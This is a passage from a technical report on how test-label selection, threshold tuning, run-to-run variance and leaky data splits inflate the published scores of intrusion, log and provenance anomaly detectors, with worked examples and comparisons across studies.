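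In every run they held back a fifth of the normal training graphs and recorded the test AUROC throughout training. They compared three checkpoints from each run: the one with the highest test AUROC under the benchmark's own early-stopping rule, the last one, and the one that gave the held-back graphs the lowest average anomaly score. The scores below are AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.

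| Detectors and data | Gain over the final checkpoint | Gain over selection on normal graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 UB-GOLD detectors, nine datasets | 5.12 (3.97 to 6.24) | 4.13 (3.32 to 4.79) |
| Eight more recent detectors, same datasets | 6.69 (5.75 to 7.61) | 7.47 (6.15 to 8.83) |
| 12 UB-GOLD detectors, anomalies taken from a different dataset | 9.84 (6.73 to 13.07) | 8.11 (5.36 to 11.00) |

The five-point gain is larger than it looks beside the ADP figures, because the scales differ. The 12 detectors averaged about 64 at the final checkpoint, 14 points above chance, so choosing the checkpoint with test labels increased their margin over chance by more than a third. On the nine main datasets, each of the 12 gained at least two points on average over both alternatives. The gap also remained with new training seeds and default hyperparameters.

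Lu and Yan also tried several other label-free rules, including the median score on held-back graphs, the training loss, a checkpoint halfway through training and one picked at random. For the rules they could apply to all 12 detectors, the gap stayed between 4.13 and 5.22 points. Better rules may exist and would narrow the gap, but the test-selected score would still rely on the test labels.

The choice of hyperparameters mattered less than the choice of checkpoint in this benchmark. With a label-free checkpoint rule in both cases, settings tuned on the test data scored 1.53 points higher on average than the defaults in the released code (interval 0.64 to 2.42). Nearly half of the total gain came from one detector, OCGTL, which improved by 8.76 points, while the other eleven improved by about 0.9 on average. When the anomalies came from a different dataset, the tuned settings were no better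 than the defaults. This comparison needed separate training runs, and it mixes the benefit of better settings with the benefit of seeing the labels. The defaults may also partly reflect earlier tuning on the same datasets, which would make the measured gap too small.

Choosing the best seed raises the reported score further. When each run was scored at its final checkpoint, the best of three seeds was 2.57 points higher than their average.

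### Luck and better checkpoints, half and half

Lu and Yan made 200 random splits of each run's test graphs to separate luck from better checkpoints, leaving out one dataset that was too demanding to process. The checkpoint chosen with the labels of one half beat the final checkpoint by 2.86 points on the other half. Choosing and scoring a checkpoint on the same half added another 3.64 points, so a little over half of the total 6.50-point gain was selection inflation. The total is larger than the 5.48-point gain for the same runs on their full test sets, presumably because scores on half as many graphs are noisier.

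The intervals are wide (0.88 to 4.94 for the real part, 1.70 to 5.64 for the rest), so the result supports nothing more precise than "about half". The share also varies widely between detectors. Choosing on separate labelled graphs raised InfoGraph-IF's score by 8.44 points and GOOD-D's by 0.28, but lowered SIGNET's by 1.45, so the gains GOOD-D and SIGNET got from selecting on the test labels seem to be entirely luck.

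Lu and Yan also shuffled the anomaly labels across graphs at random, so that no checkpoint could be better than another except by chance. The best checkpoint still beat the last by 3.80 points on average, compared with 5.32 points with the real labels. They treat the 3.80-point gap as an upper bound on the effect of noise, because the shuffled version searched the whole training run, while the real rule could stop early.

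They also ran a comparison similar to the cross-member check on Orthrus and Velox, applying the best pass from one seed to a model trained with another. About half of the gain carried over (2.55 of 5.32 points), whereas almost none did for the provenance detectors. Much of the difference comes from the InfoGraph detectors, which gained six to seven points from a pass chosen on another seed. These detectors get worse with longer training, so a better stopping rule would help anyone who uses them. Orthrus and Velox look more like SIGNET, for which a pass chosen on another seed was worse than the last pass.

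How much of the gap is luck and how much is real improvement matters most to a team that has a few labelled attacks from its own network. The molecule results suggest that such a team could recover part of the gap for some detectors by using those attacks to choose a checkpoint.

### Where the molecule results carry over to security

Lu and Yan list system security among the uses of such detectors. In their setting, as in provenance detection, the only labelled anomalies are in the test set. This makes it tempting to use the test labels for selection in any security detector built this way, and the molecule study gives good reason to expect that doing so raises the score.

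The inflation may differ in size for provenance detectors. The test data behind these results are ordinary classification datasets in which one class is treated as the anomaly, and the anomalies are often not rare. In one dataset, 31 or 32 of the 40 graphs in a half-size test were anomalous. No adversary tried to hide any of the anomalies. AUROC also averages over the whole ranking, while ADP depends on the few highest-ranked nodes and on two or three attacks, so ADP should be much noisier. These differences suggest larger inflation for provenance detectors. The measured inflation is larger, but the two sets of figures are on different scales and nobody has run both experiments on the same data.

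Other evidence suggests that the effect nearly disappears under some conditions. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, compared three detectors that look for anomalous nodes in a graph, such as fraudulent accounts. The detectors learn from 50 labelled anomalies of one kind and then have to find that kind and any others. The researchers trained each detector with ten seeds and scored every run twice, at the epoch with the best test score and at the epoch with the highest AUROC on a validation set containing 30 more labelled anomalies. The differences between the two mean scores, in AUROC points, were as follows.

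| Graph | How the anomalies arose | DEMO | NSReg | OUTPOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | small classes relabelled | 11.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Computers | small classes relabelled | 5.1 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| CS | small classes relabelled | 6.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | small classes relabelled, larger graph | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Yelp | observed fraud | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Amazon | observed fraud | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
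| T-Finance | observed fraud | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

On the three graphs with real fraud, no detector gained more than 1.4 points from the test labels. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on how a benchmark was built. That may be right, but the fraud graphs also have only one kind of anomaly, so the 30 labelled examples in the validation set are of the same kind as those in the test set, and the test labels add little. In the relabelled graphs, the test set also contains kinds of anomaly that the validation set lacks. ogbn-arxiv has such unseen kinds but still shows a small gap, which suggests that size also plays a part.

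Fraud data is closer to intrusion data than molecule data is, because the people committing fraud were trying to avoid detection. Still, a security team could expect gaps this small only if it had several dozen labelled attacks similar to future ones. Provenance detectors usually have no labelled attacks outside the test data.

### Malware, logs and network traffic

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment in 2025 or 2026 on detectors of malware, system-log anomalies or network attacks, in which the same trained models are scored both with and without test-label selection. Several similar studies measure something else or give only one of the two scores.

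*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) deliberately tunes hyperparameters on the test set because it had too few samples for a validation set, and describes the result as an oracle-style upper bound. Without a validation set, it cannot show how far the score would fall if the test labels were not used. *ContraLog* (2026), a log detector, reports how its results would change if test labels were used to pick the alert threshold, but this covers only threshold selection. For network traffic, *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) lists 18 studies that do not clearly separate validation from testing and may have tuned on the test set. The practice may therefore be common in that field, but the review does not estimate its effect on scores.

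Two further studies measure a different kind of inflation, which comes from how researchers split the data. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, compared random splits of network traffic with splits that hold out whole attack campaigns. Random splits often inflated performance because near-identical records from one attack ended up in both the training and test sets. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, also compared ways of splitting data, using two public log collections, fixed hyperparameters and thresholds chosen on validation data. On logs from a supercomputer, a classifier that counts message types had an average precision of 0.998 with a random split, but 0.448 when it trained on the earlier 70% of the logs and was tested on the rest.

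That drop of 0.55 is larger than any of the four measured with forty models per configuration, and selection on test labels did not contribute to it. Published log-detection scores are therefore likely to be higher than results in practice for more than one reason.

Log collections contain thousands of labelled anomalies, but the size of the test set seems to be a poor guide to how much tuning on it could inflate the score. In HDFS, 16,838 of 575,061 sessions are anomalous, yet the sessions contain only 589 distinct patterns of message counts. When Xiao and colleagues kept each pattern on one side of the split, the average precision of each of their six detectors had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.24 across different assignments of patterns. Most of that spread comes from the changing test set, so a researcher who tunes on a single fixed split would not see it. The spread does suggest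 that HDFS has far fewer than 16,838 independent anomalies.

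## How does the choice of alert threshold hide tuning on the test data?

Changing the threshold takes less computation than changing any other part of a configuration. Trying another learning rate means training the model again, but trying another threshold only requires counting how many of the existing scores lie above it. These counts change only when the threshold passes a score, so a computer can check every useful threshold for 300,000 test items in seconds. A researcher can therefore try hundreds of thousands of thresholds on a single trained model, and the published result may show no sign of the search.

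Such a search usually maximises F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. Suppose a test set contains four attack items and many benign ones, and a detector's eight highest scores are as follows.

| Score | Item | F1 with the threshold just below this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | attack | 0.40 |
| 0.91 | attack | 0.67 |
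| 0.88 | benign | 0.57 |
| 0.84 | attack | 0.75 |
| 0.79 | benign | 0.67 |
| 0.77 | benign | 0.60 |
| 0.74 | attack | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | benign | 0.67 |

A researcher who searches for the best F1 sets the threshold at about 0.80 and reports an F1 of 0.75. An operator has to set the threshold before any of these scores exist, using only earlier benign activity, which gives no reason to choose 0.80. If the highest benign score in the previous week was 0.89, a threshold there gives an F1 of 0.67. If it was 0.93, the F1 is 0.40.

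A small change in one score can also move the best threshold. If the third attack had scored 0.78 instead of 0.84, the best threshold would lie between 0.70 and 0.74, with an F1 of 0.73. The researcher's reported F1 would hardly change, because the researcher chooses the threshold using the test scores. For someone who had installed the detector with a threshold of 0.80, F1 would drop from 0.75 to 0.57.

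### Six threshold rules and what each one needs to know

Threshold rules differ mainly in the information they use. The examples come from the released code that Moon and colleagues read.

| Rule | Information it uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed number | Nothing from the new data, though earlier results may have suggested the number | ProvCTDG alerts above 0.5 |
| A number for each dataset | Unknown, unless the researchers explain it | Kairos has cutoffs for individual days |
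| Best F1, or a set recall, on the test data | Test scores and test labels | MAGIC's code aims for a set recall, though its paper describes a different rule |
| Highest benign validation score | Benign data from outside the test period | Velox |
| Target false-positive rate | Benign data and a rate chosen in advance | NodLink uses the 80th percentile of its benign training scores |
| Clustering of the test scores | All the test scores, without labels | Orthrus |

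A fixed threshold can be tuned on the test data even if the code never reads that data. Many anomaly scores are prediction errors whose scale depends on the model and the machine, so a fixed number that works well has usually been fitted to some data, possibly the test data. Moon and colleagues took one released Kairos model, which flags time windows, and changed only its cutoff. With a cutoff of 100, the constant used in PIDSMaker, it flagged four attack windows and one benign window, a precision of 0.80. With the highest benign validation score, 5.037, as the cutoff, it flagged the same four attack windows and 38 benign ones, a precision of 0.095. The test covers only one model, but an operator would have had no reason from the benign validation data to choose 100 over 5. Setting a separate threshold for each dataset leaves even more room for tuning, because each threshold has to suit only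 one small set of attacks.

Some researchers defend choosing the best threshold on the test data. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve methods on five datasets, three of them about network intrusion. The researchers recommend giving every model its own best-F1 threshold, because they consider a comparison fair only when each model is at its best. Some earlier papers had instead set the threshold so that the share of items flagged matched the share of anomalies in the test set. That rule also needs the test labels, since an operator doesn't know in advance that, say, 17% of next month's traffic will be attacks.

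Their argument has some merit for comparing detectors, because choosing thresholds this way stops one method from losing through a badly set one. But the resulting scores are a poor guide to how a detector would perform once installed, and very different detectors can get nearly equal scores. On one of the network datasets, DROCC had an F1 of 0.456 and OC-SVM had 0.454. DROCC caught 99.6% of the attacks, but 70% of its alerts were false. OC-SVM caught 31% of the attacks, and fewer than 8% of its alerts were false.

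Guerra and colleagues measured how much the alert threshold affects the results of their detector, Theseus. They first set the threshold at the highest score that Theseus gave to benign validation data, and its mean F1 on THEIA E3 over five seeds was 0.251. When they lowered the threshold to 0.6 times that value without retraining, the mean F1 was 0.623, and the false-positive rate rose only from 0.01% to 0.03%. They kept 0.251 as the main result and reported the rest as a sensitivity check, but less careful researchers could have reported 0.623 for the same models. The threshold also determines whether Theseus beats a simple list that flags any program whose name or path did not occur in training. The list's F1 was 0.273, slightly above that of Theseus at the preset threshold and far below it at the lower one.

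It is less clear whether clustering counts as tuning on the test data. Orthrus takes the 20 highest test scores, splits them into two groups with a standard algorithm (k-means), and raises alerts on the upper group. It uses no labels, so Moon and colleagues do not count this as test-label selection. But the rule needs the scores of the whole test period, which an operator has only once the period is over. It also assumes that an attack took place, so it would raise alerts even in a period without one. Guerra and colleagues switched the clustering off for this reason and gave Orthrus the same validation rule as the other learned detectors.

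### The false-alarm rate of the highest-validation-score rule

Setting the threshold at the highest benign validation score is probably the easiest rule in the table to defend, because it uses no test data and has no number to tune. But it results in a false-alarm rate that nobody chose.

Suppose benign activity in the test period resembles benign activity in the validation period, so that every ordering of their scores is equally likely, and no two scores are equal. Among N benign validation items and one benign test item, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The test item raises a false alarm only if its score is the highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 1/(N + 1). With M benign test items, the expected number of false alarms is M/(N + 1). For 10,000 validation items and 300,000 test items, that is about 30.

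The actual number of false alarms can be far from 30, because the threshold for every test item is the same single extreme score. Under the same assumptions, the median is about 21, and the chance of more than 90 false alarms is roughly one in 20.

The formula does not depend on the detector's quality. If the assumptions hold, a good detector and a useless one have the same expected number of false alarms and differ only in how many attacks they catch. Two papers that use this rule can therefore report very different false-alarm counts just because one had a longer validation period.

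Moon and colleagues tested the effect of validation size on CADETS E3 by changing only the validation data, keeping one trained model and its 281,585 test scores fixed. With all 111,331 validation nodes, the model raised two false alarms, close to the 2.5 that the formula predicts. They then set the threshold from 500 randomly drawn validation nodes and repeated this 100 times. The median rose to 464 false alarms, and the middle half of the draws ranged from 203 to 869. For 500 nodes the formula predicts an average of 562 and a median of about 390, so it accounts for most of the effect. This was one model on one machine, but the mechanism does not depend on the model.

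The rule therefore allows hidden tuning on the test data. A researcher could try several validation periods and keep the one with the best test result. This would use the test labels, yet "we set the threshold to the highest benign validation score" would still be true. A reader could not detect this from the description of the rule alone, and no one has documented a case of it in provenance detection.

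The assumption that benign test activity resembles the validation data can also fail. For a model trained on CLEARSCOPE, the validation data contained only 70 network connections. The model later raised 10,340 false alarms, and 8,496 of them were on network connections that had not appeared in training. A node's score is its highest over the whole test period, so a node also has more chances to cross the threshold in a week than in a day.

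An operator can choose a target false-positive rate and set the threshold to match it. If the threshold is the k-th highest of N benign validation scores, the false-alarm probability is, by the same argument, k/(N + 1). With 9,999 benign validation items, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score gives a rate of 0.1%. The lowest rate this method can reach is 1/(N + 1), so an operator who wants one false alarm per 100,000 benign items needs about 100,000 benign items to set the threshold.

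Even then, the number of alerts may exceed the target. In a test on CADETS E5 that they planned before seeing the results, Moon and colleagues set thresholds so that ten Velox models, voting together, would raise at most ten alerts a day on the validation data. On the test data, the same thresholds produced about 43 alerts a day. The models found both attacks, with 69 false alarms in 1.67 days. An operator with staff for only ten alerts a day would have had to leave most of them unchecked, but a forecast from validation data is still far more useful than one based on test labels.

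### Point adjustment in time-series anomaly detection

The threshold problem was larger in research on detecting faults and attacks in sensor readings, such as those from a water-treatment plant. Anomalies in such data usually last for a stretch of time, so many papers used a scoring rule called point adjustment, which credits a detector with the whole stretch if it flags any one reading in it. The reasoning was that one alert during a fault is enough for someone to act. Many of these papers also chose the threshold by its F1 on the test data, and some reported scores above 0.9.

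*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) showed that random scores can do as well. Suppose anomalies make up 5% of a recording, in stretches of 500 readings, and a detector gives every reading a random score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.993, it flags 0.7% of the readings. With point adjustment, it misses a stretch only if all 500 readings stay below the threshold, which happens about 3% of the time (0.993^500). In every 100,000 readings, it gets credit for about 4,850 of the 5,000 anomalous ones and raises about 665 false alarms. Its precision is 0.88, its recall 0.97 and its F1 0.92. Without point adjustment, the same alerts have an F1 of about 0.01.

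The high score depends on the threshold as much as on the adjustment. At a threshold of 0.5, the same random scores have an adjusted F1 of only 0.17, because half of all benign readings raise an alert. Getting the high score means moving the threshold towards 1 and using the test labels to decide where to stop. With anomalous stretches of 5,000 readings and a threshold of 0.999, the adjusted F1 reaches 0.99. Kim and colleagues note that random scores don't reach a high adjusted F1 when the anomalous stretches are short.

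In the paper's experiments, random scores beat most of the leading methods under point adjustment. Without the adjustment, an untrained neural network did about as well as those methods. Such a network outputs values close to zero, so its "error" is roughly the size of the input, which is large at the sudden jumps that make up many of the anomalies in these datasets. The paper proposes the untrained network as a baseline that any new method should beat. It also proposes a stricter scoring rule, PA%K, which credits a whole anomalous stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of it.

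Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the stricter rule on artificial data. Random scores had a best F1 of about 0.90 with ordinary point adjustment, 0.28 when K was 20 and 0.18 when K was 50. Lyu still describes the best F1 over a sweep of thresholds as the standard protocol in this field, so the stricter rule has changed what counts as a hit, but researchers still use the test labels to choose the threshold.

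### Threshold-free measures and best-of-N reporting

Benchmarks have since moved towards measures that need no threshold. *Volume Under the Surface* (Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues, 2022) introduced VUS, a family of measures that average over all thresholds and over different amounts of tolerance for alerts that come slightly early or late. The family includes VUS-ROC, which builds on AUROC, and VUS-PR, which builds on the precision-recall curve. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos) made VUS-PR the main measure of its 2024 benchmark, TSB-AD, which covers 40 detection methods. The benchmark uses separate labelled recordings for tuning (48 with a single sensor and 20 with several) and for the reported scores (350 and 180). Under these rules, simple statistical methods often beat neural networks.

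Liu and Paparrizos list several recent deep-learning papers that still used point adjustment. But *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) evaluated its new detector on TSB-AD without point adjustment and reported four threshold-free measures.

A threshold-free measure leaves no threshold to tune, but the other choices remain. Lyu tested this with detectors that had no skill, such as random scores and randomly placed spikes, on 250 recordings with one anomaly each. The table gives the share of recordings on which the best of several skill-free attempts reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors on that recording. Affiliation F1 gives credit for alerts close in time to an anomaly.

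| Measure | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

When each recording contains one anomaly, a random detector ranks the whole anomaly high or low largely by luck. Its AUROC therefore varies widely around 0.5, and the best of many attempts can look impressive. Precision-based measures are much harder to inflate this way, because a random detector's precision stays close to the share of anomalous readings, typically 0.34% here. But on one of the other benchmarks Lyu tried, where anomalies were less rare, many attempts also inflated a precision-based measure.

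Like the precision-based measures, ADP would be close to zero for random scores on CADETS E3, because so few of the dataset's nodes belong to an attack. Yet choosing checkpoints by test ADP roughly doubled the scores of Orthrus and Velox in Moon and colleagues' experiment. A measure that gives random detectors low scores is therefore little protection against tuning on the test data when the candidates have some skill and vary a lot between checkpoints.

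Tolerance for early and late alerts creates a smaller problem, because it also raises a random detector's score. Lyu's random detectors had a median VUS-ROC of 0.60, not 0.50. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the expected random score and dividing by the largest possible gain over it. If the expected random score is 0.60 and a perfect score is 1, a detector that scores 0.80 has an adjusted score of (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.50.

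### Good rankings without a usable threshold

The main objection to threshold-free measures is that they assess only how well a detector ranks its inputs, while an operator must also decide, before any attack, which scores raise an alert. In Guerra and colleagues' tests on THEIA E3, MAGIC had a mean AUROC of 0.976, yet no attack process scored above its preset threshold in any of the five runs. On TRACE it had an AUROC of 0.997 and again detected no attack processes.

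ADP is closer to what an analyst needs, but it has the same gap. In Moon and colleagues' tests, one Orthrus model had an ADP of 0.501, but an analyst working down its ranked list would not have reached the last attack until rank 6,754.

Averaging over all thresholds also implies a judgement about which mistakes matter most. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) argue that AUROC suits problems where a missed anomaly is the main danger, such as medical diagnosis, while the area under the precision-recall curve suits those where false alarms are a serious problem, such as intrusion detection. Alvarez and colleagues still prefer these measures to guessing a threshold when nobody knows how common attacks will be.

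Preferring a ranking measure is reasonable for comparing detectors, since fitting a threshold to the test labels at least cannot raise the score. A security team learns more from the score at a threshold set beforehand by a stated rule.

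## What performance would a practitioner typically see?

A security team that installs a detector runs one trained model on its own machines, without labels for future attacks. How well the model works depends partly on what the team did before deploying it. A researcher who says that a detector "typically" scores 0.3 could mean the result of any of four procedures, which can give quite different scores.

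### Four meanings of "typical"

The simplest procedure is to run the released code with its default settings. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five provenance detectors this way on data from a large technology company, keeping the released hyperparameters and thresholds.

Retraining a detector with the same default settings but a different random seed gives a different score. A team that trains only once is as likely to score above the median across seeds as below it.

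Some teams will adjust the settings to suit their network without being able to measure the effect on detection. An outsider can't predict their choices, but the average over a grid of reasonable hyperparameters estimates the performance such teams get. Campos trained two kinds of tree-based classifier, random forest and XGBoost, on network traffic with four limits on tree depth each, and tested them on attack campaigns kept out of training. On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, F1 averaged 0.505 over the eight combinations and ranged from 0.289 to 0.596. The random forest did best there with the deepest trees and worst with the shallowest, but the reverse was true on CIC-IDS2018 and on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The average therefore depends on which depths the grid includes, and the best depth on one network may be the worst on another.

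A team that has its own labelled attacks, from past incidents or a staged exercise, can tune the detector on them. For that team, the relevant result is the one measured after tuning on local validation data.

The hypothetical detector with four learning rates shows how much these meanings can differ. Its median over seeds was 0.52, and its average over the grid is about 0.60. Tuning on validation data gave 0.61 from one run. The released default could be any of the four rates, and if the researchers released the rate that scored best on their own test data, readers of their paper would expect 0.82.

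The right meaning of "typical" depends on the kind of detector. A team that has labelled attacks to train a classifier can hold some back for tuning, so it is reasonable to assume local tuning. Provenance detectors learn only from benign activity, so the better guess for them is the median result over seeds, with settings fixed without test labels.

### Do defaults understate a detector?

Competent practitioners may tune their software too, so testing a detector with its defaults could make it look worse than it would be in use. Moon and colleagues' results give this some support. Velox had a mean ADP of 0.18 on CADETS E3 when it used word2vec to encode file paths. Moon and colleagues report an ADP of 1.00 on the same recording with an encoding based on hashing the paths, a larger difference than changing the random seed would plausibly cause.

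But a team would have to know which encoding to choose. It can use benign data to measure how many alerts a setting produces and how well the model predicts ordinary events, but not how many attacks it misses. Choosing the hashed encoding because it did well on the CADETS attacks would again be test-label selection, and the gain might not carry over to another machine. Tuning can improve a detector, but only teams with labelled attacks can do it reliably.

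Default settings can also overstate a detector's typical performance, because somebody may have tuned them on the benchmark. The origin of PIDSMaker's defaults is unknown. The framework supports a separate tuned configuration, which Bilot and colleagues say the user creates by running a search, picking the best settings from the logged results, and storing them in a file that overrides the defaults. A new network has no such file, and making one requires a way to measure detection performance.

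Other choices have no default. The DARPA recordings give every process, file and connection an identifier, but a team working from its own logs must decide, for instance, whether two runs of the same program are one node or two. Xiao and colleagues tried several reasonable ways of doing this on one of their datasets, and MAGIC's AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.81. The AUROCs of NodLink and Orthrus each varied by less than 0.10.

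Detectors that work on graphs of network traffic show the same sensitivity. Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, rebuilt five of them in one framework. Changing only the length of the time window each graph covers moved average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, by a mean relative change of 38.3%. Giving all the detectors the same preprocessing shifted one detector's average precision by 61.8 percentage points. Practitioners who tune a detector may choose worse settings than the defaults, so it isn't safe to assume that they get better results. These studies don't measure how much tuning security teams do.

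### Variation between runs of the same detector

Provenance detectors' results vary unusually widely from run to run. PIDSMaker's *Instability* page gives three reasons. The detectors learn what is normal without seeing attacks, so small differences in what they learn can change what they flag. Their networks also start from random weights, and training involves random choices, such as which examples the model sees together. Bilot and colleagues add that some runs learn features useful for detection while others don't, and that the root cause is still unknown.

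The framework uses relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, to compare variation between detectors with different average scores. A mean ADP of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives a relative standard deviation of 50%.

*Sometimes Simpler is Better* ran each detector five times and reported the mean, lowest and best ADP along with this relative measure. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) state two main claims in the instructions for checking its results, published in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*. The first, based on the best ADP of the five runs, is that a simple architecture can match the best existing detectors. The second is that results differ significantly each time someone trains a system from scratch. Someone who trains Velox once will therefore usually get less than the best score used to support the first claim.

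Moon and colleagues' reference comparison shows how large the differences are at the end of training, when nobody uses test labels to choose the checkpoint.

| Detector and recording | Mean ADP of five runs | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NodLink, CADETS E3 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Orthrus with clustering of test scores, CADETS E3 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Flash, CADETS E3 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
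| Kairos, CLEARSCOPE E3 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Kairos, THEIA E3 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| OCR-APT, CADETS E3 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Two people running NodLink with the same code and data could get very different results, one a detector that ranks the attacks near the top and the other a detector that is useless. OCR-APT's results hardly vary, perhaps partly because its training uses attack labels. A detector can also be consistent because it always fails. On THEIA, all five NodLink runs had an ADP of 0.00 after rounding.

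For the forty-model configurations of Orthrus and Velox, Moon and colleagues gave a 95% interval for the mean instead of the range. These intervals are narrower than the spread of single-run scores because they describe an average over forty runs, but that spread can be estimated from them. On CADETS, the interval for Orthrus is 0.22 to 0.35, which implies a standard error of about 0.033. Multiplying by the square root of 40 gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.21, or 75% of the mean of 0.28. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 80% of the mean for both detectors on THEIA. For Velox on CADETS, the standard deviation is about 0.27 against a mean of 0.18, or 150%.

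With a spread that wide, the mean can poorly describe the result one team gets. ADP can't go below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the mean requires many low scores and a few high ones. Suppose 32 of 40 models scored 0.05 and the other eight scored 0.70. The mean would be 0.18 and the standard deviation 0.26, close to the estimates for Velox on CADETS, but the median would be 0.05. The real distribution is surely less extreme than this example, but its median is probably still below the published mean, and a team that trains one model should plan for the median.

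PIDSMaker's documentation recommends running each configuration at least three to five times. That is enough to expose instability, but it gives only a rough estimate of typical performance. With a standard deviation of 0.21, the average of five Orthrus runs on CADETS would fall between about 0.10 and 0.46 in 95% of attempts. Two groups could each run the detector five times and correctly report averages that differ by a factor of three.

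The choice of machine matters about as much as the seed. At the end of training, Orthrus with word2vec had a mean ADP of 0.28 on CADETS E3, 0.27 on THEIA E3 and 0.12 on CLEARSCOPE E3. On the later E5 recordings, it scored 0.24 on CLEARSCOPE and 0.003 on THEIA. The repaired Velox scored 0.18, 0.42, 0.05, 0.29 and 0.28 on the same recordings, in the same order. The medians are 0.24 for Orthrus and 0.28 for Velox, well below the near-perfect ADP that Bilot and Pasquier describe for both detectors on CADETS E3. These medians come from five recordings of staged exercises, not a sample of company networks, but they are the closest available estimate of what a team would see on an unfamiliar machine.

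### Picking the best of several runs

Given this variation, the PIDSMaker documentation advises researchers to publish the mean and standard deviation. For practical deployment, it suggests that "you may select the best-performing run from multiple attempts", but the same page warns that a single good run may not be reproducible.

A deployer who follows the advice needs to know which run is best. If a team trains NodLink five times on its own benign logs, one model may be much better than the others, but the team needs labelled attacks to find out which, and most sites have few or none. Benign error is a poor substitute, because a model that never raises an alert would have the fewest false alarms.

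The team also cannot reuse the model from a benchmark's best run, because a provenance detector learns the normal activity of particular machines. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, detectors trained on another host lost an average of 0.27 in AUROC. If the team retrains on local data, its results will again vary randomly from run to run.

The advice makes more sense for a team that can stage attacks on its own network. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all training runs produce a good model that catches 90% of attacks, and the other half produce a bad one that catches 10%. A model picked at random catches the next attack half the time. If the team stages one attack and picks a model that caught it, that model has a 90% chance of being good, and it catches the next attack 82% of the time. If all the runs were about equally good, catching the staged attack would mostly be luck. The comment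 that some runs learn useful features and others don't suggests that provenance detectors are closer to the case where runs differ widely, though nobody has tested this with fresh attacks on the same machine. The staged attack also has to resemble the real ones.

A team without labelled attacks can keep all its models and let them vote, raising an alert only when several agree. The team then doesn't have to choose one model, but an analyst may still not see the alert. In one of Moon and colleagues' replays on THEIA E5, four of five models agreed on two attack nodes, but earlier alerts had already used up the limit of ten alerts. On CADETS E5, a limit of ten let through alerts for both attacks, while a limit of five let through neither.

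### Leaky splits in network traffic

A practitioner may see worse performance than a paper reports even if no researcher used the test labels to choose a configuration. One common cause is a leaky split, which puts near-copies of one attack, such as thousands of almost identical password-guessing connections, in both the training and test data.

Campos first followed the usual practice on CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of about 2.8 million network flows (summaries of connections). With a random 70/30 split and default hyperparameters, a random forest separated attacks from benign traffic with an F1 of 0.997. Ten-fold cross-validation, also with shuffled data, gave 0.999. Campos then trained on all but one attack campaign, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each campaign. The dataset has no campaign identifiers, so Campos grouped some attacks by the day they took place.

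The last column of the table comes from a further experiment, in which Campos trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

| Classifier and test dataset | F1, random 70/30 split | F1, campaigns held out (best of four depths) | F1, trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, CIC-IDS2017 | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.459 |
| XGBoost, CIC-IDS2017 | not run | 0.596 | 0.274 |
| Random forest, CIC-IDS2018 | not run | 0.767 | 0.776 |
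| XGBoost, CIC-IDS2018 | not run | 0.580 | 0.381 |

The random forest that looked nearly perfect caught only 38% of the attack flows when Campos held out whole campaigns. Leakage probably explains much of the drop, but in the stricter experiment Campos also limited the depth of the trees, tuned the models by grid search and removed some of the benign training data. The random forest was still improving at the greatest depth tried, so deeper trees might have recovered some of the loss. Some of the held-out campaigns also used tools that were not in the training data, which makes the test harder regardless of leakage, but real defenders face the same difficulty. The table's third column is slightly optimistic because it shows the best of four depths, as judged on the held-out campaigns.

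Poor data also contributed. On a version of CIC-IDS2017 in which other researchers had corrected the labels and how connections were divided, XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.949 with campaigns held out. The corrected data kept only successful attacks, which may have made the attacks easier to detect. On UNSW-NB15, an older dataset, attacks remained easy to tell from benign traffic. The random forest had a balanced accuracy (the average of its recall on attacks and on benign traffic) of 99.3% with campaigns held out. Random splits therefore don't always hide a large drop in performance, so readers can't correct results from them by a fixed amount.

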